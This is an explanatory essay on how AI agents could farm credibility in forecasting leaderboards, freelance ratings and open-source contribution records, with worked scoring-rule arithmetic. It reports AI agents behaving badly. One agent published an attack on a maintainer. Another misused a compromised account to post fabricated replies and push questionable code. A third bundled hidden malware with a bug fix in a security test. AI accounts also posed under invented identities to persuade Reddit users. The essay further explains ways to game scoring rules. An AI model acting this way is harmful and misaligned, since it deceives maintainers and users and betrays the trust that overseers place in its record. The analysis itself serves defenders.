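# How AI agents could farm credibility in human reputation and track-record systems

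## What a track record tells you, and what automation changes

A track record is a history of someone's past claims or acts and how they turned out, which other people use to judge what that person will do next. Forecasting websites, prediction markets, freelance platforms and software projects all keep track records. Credibility farming, also called reputation farming, means building a record chiefly to gain people's trust, using methods that make someone look more reliable than they are. People can do this by hand, but several of the methods take much less effort with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as posting, trading or submitting code, with little human direction.

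A record can mislead even when nobody is farming credibility. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, have each answered 100 yes-or-no questions on a website that displays an average error score, where lower is better. Ana's score is 0.0475 and Ben's is 0.21. A reader who wanted advice on a close election would probably pick Ana. But Ana answered only questions about unlikely events, such as whether a given minister would resign this week. She gave each event a 5% chance, and five of the hundred happened. Anyone who knew that such events happen about one time in twenty could have matched her score. Ben answered contested questions on which other forecasters gave 50%. He said 70% on half of them and 30% on the rest, and the events happened at those rates. Ben therefore knew something the other forecasters did not, despite his worse score. Ana may also know a great deal, but her score isn't evidence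 that she knows more than how often such events happen.

People use a track record to infer future reliability from past conduct when they can't observe reliability directly. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as a form of capital with a level, which is how good the evaluations are, and a maturity, which is how much evidence lies behind them. A perfect rating from three customers and a perfect rating from three thousand have the same level, but the second should bring in more business. That future business gives the record's owner a reason to behave well, since misconduct would destroy it, but it also gives other people a reason to manufacture the same record without the good conduct.

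### Why a good record has to cost the unreliable more

Ben's record is worth reading because someone who knew nothing would have had trouble producing it. The general condition comes from the economics of job markets, where an employer can see an applicant's schooling but not her ability. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, supposes two groups of workers, one producing f₁ and the other a larger amount f₂. A year of schooling costs the less productive group c₁ and the more productive group a smaller amount c₂. Employers pay f₂ to anyone with at least e* years of schooling and f₁ to everyone else. The less productive stay away if the schooling costs them more than the rise in pay (c₁e* > f₂ − f₁), and the more productive enrol if it costs them less (c₂e* < f₂ − f₁). Both hold when

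(f₂ − f₁)/c₁ < e* < (f₂ − f₁)/c₂

and such an e* exists only because c₁ is larger than c₂. Schooling teaches nothing in this version of the model. It sorts people purely because it costs the able less.

The same arithmetic works for track records. Suppose that winning a reader's trust is worth $60, and that each good entry on a record costs a reliable participant $1 and an unreliable one $3. A reader who demands 30 entries keeps the unreliable out, since they would have to spend $90 to gain $60. Any demand between 20 and 60 entries would work. If automation cuts both costs tenfold, 30 entries cost an unreliable participant only $9, so everybody gets in. The record can still separate the two groups, but only if readers notice the change and raise their demand to between 200 and 600 entries. If automation instead brings the unreliable participant's cost down to the reliable one's, no number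 of entries can separate them, and the record no longer shows readers whom to trust.

A similar gap closed for written job applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before large language models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation better to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her asking price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether she would complete the job. After the models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion.

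Employers then leaned harder on track records. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million applications around the platform's launch of its own AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between hearing back and the worker's reputation score, which the platform computes from past reviews, rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues describe reputation as harder to fake than a cover letter. It may also have been a poor guide: by Galdin and Silbert's estimate, workers' observable characteristics, reputation among them, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. (They infer ability from a model of bids and effort, so the figure is only as good as the model.)

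How much harm followed is less clear. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the market with no written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the months after the real launch. Totals can stay flat while the jobs go to different people, though a large drop in the ability of those hired should eventually lower completion rates. The applicants were people using a writing tool, not AI agents farming credibility, but the episode suggests that when text becomes easy to produce, employers rely more on track records, which makes a false one more valuable.

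### The kinds of record, and who reads them

Scored forecasts are the type of track record with the most developed theory. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) recount in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% of entrants "superforecasters", and that recruiters hire from the rankings on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Trading profits also serve as a track record on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. On the prediction markets that use play money, a trader's place on the leaderboard is most of the reward.

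Ratings by others are stars and reviews. On Freelancer.com, they feed into the score that determines the order in which an employer sees applicants. AI agents now have an equivalent in ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of agents. One of its registries stores feedback about agents for anyone deciding whether to deal with them. The standard's contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

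In open-source software, a contributor's track record is usually their accepted work. They submit a pull request (a proposed change to a project), and a maintainer accepts (merges) or rejects it. Other maintainers can look at the contributor's merged requests when deciding how closely to check the next one. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes a formal version of this for AI agents that write patches, review code and audit security. An agent's reputation would help determine which checks its code must pass before merging.

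### What the scores measure

The error score on Ana and Ben's website is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The outcomes Ben rated at 70% happened 70% of the time, so he averaged 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Some writers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, as *Calibration in Context* (2026) does, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Brier scores from two sites are comparable only if both sites use the same version.

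The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true probability. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) tell the history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 as a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". An improper rule shows what he was avoiding. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a large forecasting platform, considers paying forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. For the question of whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, and a dishonest 5% earns 0.80. Under the Brier score the expected penalty for saying q when the true chance is p works out as

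p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

For the die, the honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.139, and the 5% answer has one of 0.153. The second term adds a penalty for any departure from the true probability. The first term depends only on the question, so a forecaster who may choose her questions can shrink it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) proves theorems about this weakness.

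Properness also assumes that the forecaster wants a good score, whereas most competitions reward a high rank. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and faces a rival who reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely, whereas reporting 95% wins if it does happen. Some forecasters do act on this incentive. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

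Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that things called 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated: 5 of her 100 events at 5% came true, and 35 of his 50 at 70%. What separates them is discrimination, or how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not (the technical literature often calls it resolution). *Calibration in Context* splits the average score into three parts:

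score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the events' overall frequency as the forecast. Half of Ben's events happened, so his uncertainty is 0.25. His forecasts were each 0.2 above or below the 0.5 base rate, so his discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04 and his score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.21. Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.0475 = 0.0475. Her discrimination is zero, and her better score comes entirely from the lower uncertainty of her questions.

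A relative score, which compares a forecaster with others on the same questions, removes most of this distortion. Sempere and Lawsen define the relative Brier score as the forecaster's own score minus that of the crowd's combined forecast. Ben's is 0.21 − 0.25 = −0.04, and a negative score means he beat the crowd. If the crowd also said 5% on Ana's questions, hers is zero. Metaculus's version, the peer score, uses the logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is the forecaster's average difference from everyone else, multiplied by 100, so higher is better. If Ben and Ana are the only forecasters and an event happens after he gave it 80% and she gave it 50%, Ben scores 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5) = +47 and Ana scores −47. The peer scores on any question sum to zero, which makes them fairer on easy questions but also makes each score depend on who else made a forecast.

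### What a reader takes for granted

Someone who trusts a record on sight usually assumes four things about it, and each method of farming attacks one of them.

1. The questions were hard enough to be informative. Ana's were not, and a farmer could pick such questions on purpose.
2. The forecasts committed to something. Someone who says 50% on every one of Ben's questions is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody anything. A prediction worded so loosely that either outcome fits is worse, because its author can claim it as a success afterwards.
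3. The participants were independent. Sybil accounts are several accounts that look independent but belong to one operator. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could use such accounts to enter bad forecasts on her own questions, which would lift her relative score without any change in her accuracy.
4. The events recorded took place. In wash trading, someone trades with himself or a partner to create the appearance of activity without taking real risk. Ratings have the same weakness, and *AgentValve* cites measurements showing that feedback in the ERC-8004 registries rarely comes with declared evidence of an interaction behind it.

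An auditor who checked every entry against reality would catch an invented transaction but would pass Ana's record, because everything on it is true. To catch easy questions and empty forecasts, the auditor would need to check what the entries could have revealed about whoever made them.

### Which costs fall and which do not

Automation most obviously reduces the time and patience needed to make many forecasts. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores, counts a skipped question as zero and scores each forecast for as long as it stands. Entrants therefore do better if they answer everything early and keep their answers current, which takes a person hours of dull work. An agent can do this around the clock, and bots already enter such contests, including a 2026 tournament that compared them with professional forecasters. A long record is therefore no longer the decent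 evidence of human effort it used to be. A passable score doesn't require much knowledge either. Metaculus says that copying the crowd's forecast can earn decent scores, so it hides that forecast for the opening period of many tournament questions. High volume isn't necessarily farming, since some agents may forecast well. Researchers are training models specifically to forecast, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scoring rules as training rewards.

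Plausible text has become easy to produce for the people who used to find it hardest. In Cui and colleagues' data, using the AI tool raised the tailoring of a cover letter by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who already wrote well-tailored letters gained less. Workers sent most of the AI-written letters with little or no editing. In Spence's terms, c₁ was falling towards c₂. The same change could happen to the explanations that accompany a forecast or a pull request, though evidence about cover letters does not establish how far it has gone.

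Running many accounts is also cheap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. An owner may have honest reasons to run 88 agents, and the researchers may have missed some owners. Still, anyone who treated agreement among Moltbook accounts as agreement among independent parties could be badly wrong. Where registration is open, the fee is hardly an obstacle. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) finds that a single feedback record is enough to fabricate an ERC-8004 agent's reputation, and that this costs $0.0027 to $0.055, depending on the blockchain.

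Automation leaves other barriers roughly unchanged. An agent that buys a losing contract on a real-money market loses the same amount a person would, and an owner who forfeits a deposit after misconduct loses the same amount whoever wrote the software. Such entry costs also burden honest participants. Reid and colleagues note that the usual checks against duplicate accounts rely on state-issued papers, phone numbers or credit cards, which agents cannot generate at will, although platforms find these checks hard to apply at scale.

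A track record also takes time to build, however fast the software runs. Metaculus uses the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A forecaster who says no has to wait until 2030 for the credit. Gatta and colleagues note that when an agent abandons a ruined identity, its owner has to win back demand over time, even if a new identity is free. But waiting takes no attention, and an operator can build many records at once. An operator who opened a thousand accounts today could have a thousand records a year from now, and could show readers only the ones that came out well.

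## The difference between earning credibility and farming it

Most people who build a track record want others to see it. A student may fix bugs in a well-known program mainly to impress employers. If the fixes are good, the employers learn something true about her. Her work would count as farming only if her method made her look more reliable than she is.

Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, defines the practice as "artificially inflating one's status or credibility within a community" by manipulating interactions and contributions. The word "artificially" is hard to apply to someone whose contributions are genuine. A more exact test compares two probabilities. Let R be the record that a reader sees and M the method that produced it. The record overstates reliability when

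P(reliable | R, M) < P(reliable | R)

Credibility is farmed when a reader who knew how the record came about would trust its owner less than a reader who saw only the record. Suppose maintainers merge 90% of a careful contributor's pull requests and 20% of a careless one's, and a profile lists six merged requests. If the owner sent only six, the record is strong evidence of care, because a careless contributor would get all six merged about once in 16,000 tries. If the owner sent thirty, a careless contributor would get six merged on average.

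Either half of the definition can hold without the other. The student wanted credit, but her record didn't mislead anyone. Ana's forecasting score overstated her skill, but if she answered those questions because she enjoyed them, she wasn't farming.

Neil (2026), who maintains an open-source project, describes a harder case. He received three pull requests that apparently corrected spelling and grammar. He found them "harmless and correct" but closed all three because he had concluded that they "weren't about our project at all". Anyone who read the requests would have seen how small the changes were. But if he had merged them, someone who saw only the sender's name on the project's list of contributors might have assumed the sender was a programmer who knew the code. Neil was guessing about the motive, and he didn't know whether a person or an AI had submitted the requests.

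### Kai Gritun's two weeks

In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security company Socket who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB, got an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent, mentioned "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a platform for running personal AI agents, and offered to work on PouchDB's open issues, starting small "to prove quality".

CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the account was created on February 1 and within about two weeks had opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories (the online homes of projects' code). CSO Online also counts 23 commits, or recorded code changes, across 22 projects. Some of the changes that projects had accepted or were considering were to widely used software, including the development tool Nx and a Cloudflare toolkit. The GitHub profile didn't disclose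 that Kai Gritun was an AI, and Lawson knew only because of the email. Kai Gritun also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw.

One reading is that Kai Gritun was a capable worker who did useful work and then mentioned it when looking for more. The code passed human review, and Socket, which raised the alarm, agreed that it had improved open source software. AI authorship isn't a bad sign in itself, either. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from five commercial coding agents and a matched set from people. Projects later reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about half the rate for people. But quality differed by vendor, so we can't assume Codex's figure applies to Kai Gritun.

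The less friendly reading is that the merges came too quickly to show much commitment. Kai Gritun sent about seven requests a day and rarely sent more than one to the same repository, whereas a maintainer who hears that someone has six merged requests may picture a person who spent weeks learning a project's code and will still be around if a fix breaks something. Socket worried that "trust can be accumulated quickly and converted into influence or revenue". The email also left out the total of 103 requests, which makes six merges look less impressive. Many of the others may still have been waiting for review, though, and anyone could look up the full list on GitHub.

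The patches could be good and still give a hurried reader too high an opinion of whoever sent them. But it is hard to call this farming with any confidence without knowing what the record was for.

### What anyone knows about the motive

Socket inferred a motive from the paid services and the choice of well-known projects. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, since plenty of honest freelancers both advertise and fix bugs. The published accounts identify neither Kai Gritun's operator nor the instructions the agent was following. Socket wrote that whether the agent had malicious instructions was "almost beside the point". That's fair for a maintainer deciding how closely to check a patch, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the agent was farming.

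The operator of MJ Rathbun, a similar agent, did offer an explanation. The agent had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator had told it to find repositories, write code and open pull requests with very little supervision. Those instructions could produce much the same public activity as Kai Gritun's without any plan to gain trust, so the activity alone doesn't show the motive.

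The operator's account doesn't settle much either. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh notes that nobody can verify it, and that the operator may have made up the configuration file he published. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. Those estimates concern the attack, but anyone trying to establish why Kai Gritun sent its pull requests would also lack the private logs.

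To decide how far to rely on an agent's record, a reader needs to know whether the work was real, whether the agent was honest about its identity, and whether the record predicts how the agent will behave on the task she has in mind. She often doesn't need to know the agent's motive for building the record.

### Was the work real?

In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warned maintainers about accounts that were collecting credit for work they hadn't done. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Pursell, 2024) describes outsiders commenting on or approving pull requests that projects had closed long before. Gooding explains that when someone approves an old merged pull request in a high-profile project, their GitHub activity feed shows that they approved a merged change. A casual visitor could take them for one of the project's reviewers.

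Solar Designer (2024), in a reply with the same title, relayed a cleverer version involving Linux. Linux developers email changes to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, and GitHub holds only a mirror of the code. On March 31, 2024, a developer emailed a request to merge some changes. About two hours later, someone who apparently had nothing to do with the work opened a GitHub pull request containing the identical commit. Torvalds merged the emailed version. When the mirror updated, GitHub matched the commit's identifier and marked the stranger's pull request as merged too, which made it look as if Torvalds had accepted the stranger's work.

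Both tricks fail once a reader checks who wrote the code. Neither report mentions AI agents, and for years people have had ordinary reasons to send worthless contributions. Gooding recalled that job seekers flooded the Express.js project with spam pull requests in February 2024, and that spam connected with the cryptocurrency project tea.xyz followed in March. Pursell listed the approval trick as an active form of reputation farming but listed its use in attacks as "unknown".

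Kai Gritun's case is different because at least some of the agent's work was real. Checking authorship would confirm that its account submitted the patches, but not who or what was behind the account.

### Was the identity honest?

The fullest evidence on AI accounts with false identities comes from an experiment in Reddit's r/ChangeMyView community, which has almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Reddit accounts also collect karma, the site's measure of reputation.

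From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling the community. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, language models saw only the post's title and text.
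- In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winner after at least ten minutes. The researchers said one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content, so these accounts had more supervision than a fully autonomous agent would.

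They commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were not later deleted. Personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, against a human baseline of 3%. The personalised rate was in the 99th percentile of regular commenters, and in the 98th among experts who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The experiment detected little benefit from personal details, since the uncertainty ranges for the personalised and generic rates overlapped almost completely. All these rates should be read with caution, because the excluded posts, more than half of the total, may have differed from the rest.

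The accounts gained more than 10,000 karma. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they posted 1,783 comments in total, which earned 137 deltas. The posters really did award those deltas, so the deltas were a largely genuine record of persuasiveness. But some of the persuasion relied on invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A reader might reasonably give more weight to a comment about trauma if they believed a trauma counsellor had written it.

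The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community afterward. The community's moderators said they would have refused permission, and called the study "unauthorized" in an announcement reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The users the researchers were trying to persuade had not agreed to take part, or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics. Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, calling the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

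The experiment doesn't quite fit the definition of farming, because the researchers wanted to measure persuasion and the karma was a by-product. But an operator who wanted standing could use the same method. According to the abstract, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Some may have suspected it and kept quiet, but the accounts still collected karma for four months.

An agent can also use an identity that somebody else has built. In May 2026 a developer for Fedora, a version of Linux, found that an AI agent had been working through an existing contributor's account. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) says the agent reassigned bugs, posted fabricated replies and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Fedora's installer. The contributor said his credentials had been compromised, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's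 Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. If he was right, whoever ran the agent had taken over an existing reputation instead of farming a new one. The motive was still unknown in June.

### Does the record predict the next task?

A record made up entirely of real work can still be a poor guide to what its owner will do next. The best-known example is xz-utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did about two years of real work on it and gained the maintainers' trust. In 2024 the project released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) stresses that the malicious releases came from an account that was already trusted.

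The earlier work was good evidence that Jia Tan could maintain software. It was poor evidence of honesty, because an attacker who needs trust has every reason to behave well until he gets it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difference clear:

odds of attacker after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | attacker) / P(record | honest)

Suppose that one in 1,000 people seeking the right to publish a project's releases is a patient attacker, and that patient attackers and honest contributors are equally likely to complete two years of good work. The fraction on the right is then 1, so after two good years the chance that a given contributor is a patient attacker is still one in 1,000. The record weeds out incompetent people and impatient attackers. To distinguish patient attackers from honest contributors, a maintainer would need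 evidence that honest contributors are more likely to produce, such as a verified identity or good conduct when abuse would already have benefited an attacker.

Useful work can also disguise harmful work within a single contribution. In a UK government security test, an AI agent bundled hidden malware with a working bug fix, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

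One partial remedy is to keep separate reputations for separate kinds of work. *AgentReputation* proposes "context-conditioned reputation cards", so that success at writing patches need not count as evidence that an agent can audit security. This would help when someone uses a record from one task to get a very different task. It would help less against an agent that behaves well at the same task until abuse becomes worthwhile, and *AgentReputation* lists adversaries who adapt among its unsolved problems.

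### When spending a reputation pays

Someone with a good reputation can keep earning from it or spend it on one abuse. Let h be what the reputation earns each month, T the number of months it would take to build a replacement, and C the cost of building it. Over those T months, an honest owner earns hT and still has the reputation at the end. An owner who abuses it collects a single gain G, pays C, and also has a good reputation at the end. Abuse therefore pays when G − C is greater than hT, or

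G > hT + C

Abusing a credible record once is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the future value lost plus the cost of a new record. This assumes that victims always find out, that the abuser faces no other punishment, and that a new identity can earn as much as the old one.

A programmer might earn an extra $500 a month because of her reputation in open source. If she abused that reputation and lost it, rebuilding it would take 24 months and 200 merged pull requests, each requiring two hours of work that she values at $50 an hour. She would lose $12,000 in income and $20,000 in labour, so the abuse would have to bring in more than $32,000 to be worthwhile. Accepting $10,000 to slip malicious code into a project would leave her worse off, even if she had no moral objection.

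Now suppose she can automate the work. RepoKeeper, an AI tool that reads issues, writes code and opens pull requests, has an advertised cost of about one cent per request. If maintainers merge one request in four, she needs 800 requests, which cost $8. (Her real costs would be higher, since she would have to set up and supervise the tool.) The threshold falls to $12,008, and the $10,000 offer still isn't worth taking, because she would spend two years without the income from her reputation.

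Automation makes a much bigger difference if it also shortens the wait. If she can rebuild in one month, she loses only $500 in income and the threshold drops to $508. The $10,000 offer is now very profitable, and an abuse worth $600 is profitable too. If she already has a spare account with an equally good record, she doesn't have to wait, and the threshold is the $8 it costs to replace the spare.

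GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes friction as the "natural, if imperfect filter" that long protected trust in open source. In this calculation, friction raises both C and T. The computing costs in C are easy to estimate, but how far T can fall is much less certain. Kai Gritun got patches merged within two weeks, but permission to publish a project's releases requires far more trust. If maintainers grant that permission only after years of acquaintance, cheap patches won't shorten the wait much.

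The condition also depends on the chance of getting caught. If victims discover an abuse with probability d, it becomes G > d(hT + C), because an abuser who escapes notice keeps the old reputation. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the programmer's original threshold falls from $32,000 to $8,000, so the $10,000 offer is profitable even without automation. Low odds of discovery are plausible, since Socket says the xz-utils backdoor was found by accident.

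Many people suspect that a government was behind the xz-utils attack. For such an attacker, access to computers around the world could easily be worth more than two years of work, so making records easier to build would change the decision very little. It would matter more for small frauds, which used to bring in too little to justify losing a good reputation. Kai Gritun's known activity included no such abuse, and among the cases here, only xz-utils shows someone building a long record of real work and then exploiting it.

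## Many easy predictions

Ana's low error score came from the questions she happened to answer. A forecaster who wants a low score can choose such questions on purpose, without misstating any probability. Suppose Clara answers only questions on which the true probability is 98%, and says 98% every time. Her expected Brier score is 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196. Dan answers only questions on which the true probability is 70%, and says 70% every time. His expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Clara's expected score is less than a tenth of Dan's, even though both always give the right probability.

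Now suppose the crowd forecasts 98% on Clara's questions and 60% on Dan's. The crowd's expected score on Clara's questions is 0.0196, the same as hers, so her relative score is 0. Its expected score on Dan's questions is 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22, so his relative score is 0.21 − 0.22 = −0.01. Lower is better, so Dan now ranks ahead of Clara.

The misleading ranking emerges after far fewer questions than the correct one. On any single question, Dan beats the crowd by 0.07 if the event happens and loses to it by 0.13 if it doesn't, so luck easily hides his average advantage of 0.01. He would need about 340 independent questions before that advantage was twice its standard error (the typical error that luck produces in an average). The gap between his raw score and Clara's would reach twice its standard error after about six questions each.

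In real data too, differences between questions can be much larger than differences between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models and found that the choice of question accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and the choice of model for 0.5%. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only seven models, and it would presumably be larger in a group with a wider range of ability. Still, when two forecasters answer different questions, the difference between their average scores may be mostly due to the questions.

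### When it pays to skip a question

In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen worked out which questions a forecaster should skip if she only wants a low average Brier score. If her average is p(1 − p), where p is below one half, she should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly.

An honest forecast on a question with probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 0.25 at q = 1/2 and falls symmetrically back to 0 at q = 1. Any q between p and 1 − p is closer to 1/2 than p is, so its expected score is higher than p(1 − p). Adding a score above the current average raises the average, and a higher Brier score is worse.

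Dan's average of 0.21 equals 0.3 × 0.7, so he should skip everything between 30% and 70%. If he does, his average will fall and the range he should skip will widen. Once his average reaches 0.09, he should skip everything between 10% and 90%. Clara should already skip everything between 2% and 98%. A forecaster who followed the rule for long enough would answer only questions with nearly certain outcomes, which hardly anyone needs forecast.

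Sempere and Lawsen also proved that, in a narrower range, any forecast worsens the forecaster's average whatever happens. For an average of b², that range is between b and 1 − b. Clara's average is 0.0196, or 0.14², so her range is between 14% and 86%. If she said 80% and the event happened, she would score 0.04, which is still worse than her average.

Relative scores put Dan ahead of Clara, but averaging those scores still gives forecasters a reason to skip some questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. If she says 0%, her relative score is 0 − 0.05² = −0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tended to average −0.05 or better, so this perfect answer would hurt a good forecaster's average. If she skips the question, people preparing for the event won't learn from her that they don't need to.

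### Choosing the moment

A forecaster can also turn a hard question into an easy one by waiting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes Prophet Arena, a forecasting test for language models, notes that an event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the outcome. Prophet Arena therefore leaves out forecasts made in the last three hours. An agent that watched thousands of open questions and answered each one only after the news had settled it could build an excellent average score without any foresight. This would earn little in a Metaculus contest that adds up scores, because a forecast that stands for only the last 1% of the time a question is open earns about 1% of the points.

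Even a forecaster who makes all his predictions at once can look more accurate than he is if the correct ones resolve first. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives an example with ten questions, each of which has a 50% chance of resolving "yes" this week and otherwise resolves "no" after five years. A forecaster who predicts 99% on all ten will look brilliant after a week, because about five will have resolved "yes" and the ones he got wrong will still be open. Metaculus keeps each question in the scoring period it first assigned, so he can't win an early medal this way, but he could still tell potential clients that he had been right five times out of five.

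In 2021 the scoring rule on two public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, made this kind of question even more tempting. The rule averaged a forecaster's score over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't, the question ends in "no" after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says x for those two weeks and 0% afterward has an expected score of

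0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x²

and the lowest value comes at x = 74%, although she believes 10%. Sempere and Lawsen noted that Metaculus avoided the problem by counting the days between an early ending and the scheduled close as zeros. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the flaw, and that the in-house site its superforecasters used had a proper rule.

### Copying the crowd

A forecaster who can see other people's answers can do well without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 40% and 80%, and a third submits the average, 60%. If the event happens, she scores 0.16 and the other two average 0.20 (0.36 and 0.04). If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.36 and they average 0.40 (0.16 and 0.64). Lower scores are better, so she beats their average by 0.04 either way.

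Sempere and Lawsen proved that the copier always comes out ahead unless everyone agrees, in which case she ties. Her lead equals the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean, so it grows as people disagree more. Here both forecasts are 0.2 from the mean, so her lead is 0.2² = 0.04.

The result depends on comparing her with the average of other people's scores. If the site compares her with the score of the crowd's combined forecast instead, she gets exactly zero. Metaculus has used both comparisons. In a worked example of its older relative score, a bot that always entered the median forecast scored 0.00 every day. Most people did worse, because the crowd's forecast is hard to beat. Metaculus explained in an essay on its scoring choices that many found their negative scores demoralising, which was one reason it began moving to the peer score in late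 2023. That change also rewarded copying, because peer scores average zero and a copier's is usually positive. In the example above, copying 60% earns about +6 if the event happens and +14 if it doesn't.

One of the two authors, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus in 2021, thought that someone who mindlessly entered the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had a worse record per question than the community forecast. Both observations concern a points system that Metaculus stopped using as its main score in late 2023.

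Sempere and Lawsen weren't very worried, because copying is dull and the points brought little beyond personal satisfaction. Those reasons are weaker for software, which can copy thousands of forecasts automatically, and for an operator who wants a credential to show customers. Sempere and Lawsen also thought that people who start near the median and adjust it a little may improve the crowd's forecast and learn from the practice. But pure copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, since many of the copied forecasts stay in place after the facts have changed.

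### Averages reward skipping and sums reward volume

How a site combines scores affects whether a forecaster gains by answering one more question. If the site averages scores, a new score helps only if it is better than the forecaster's existing average, which is a reason to be selective. If the site sums peer scores, any score above zero helps, so forecasters have a reason to answer every question on which they expect a positive score, even if they have barely read it.

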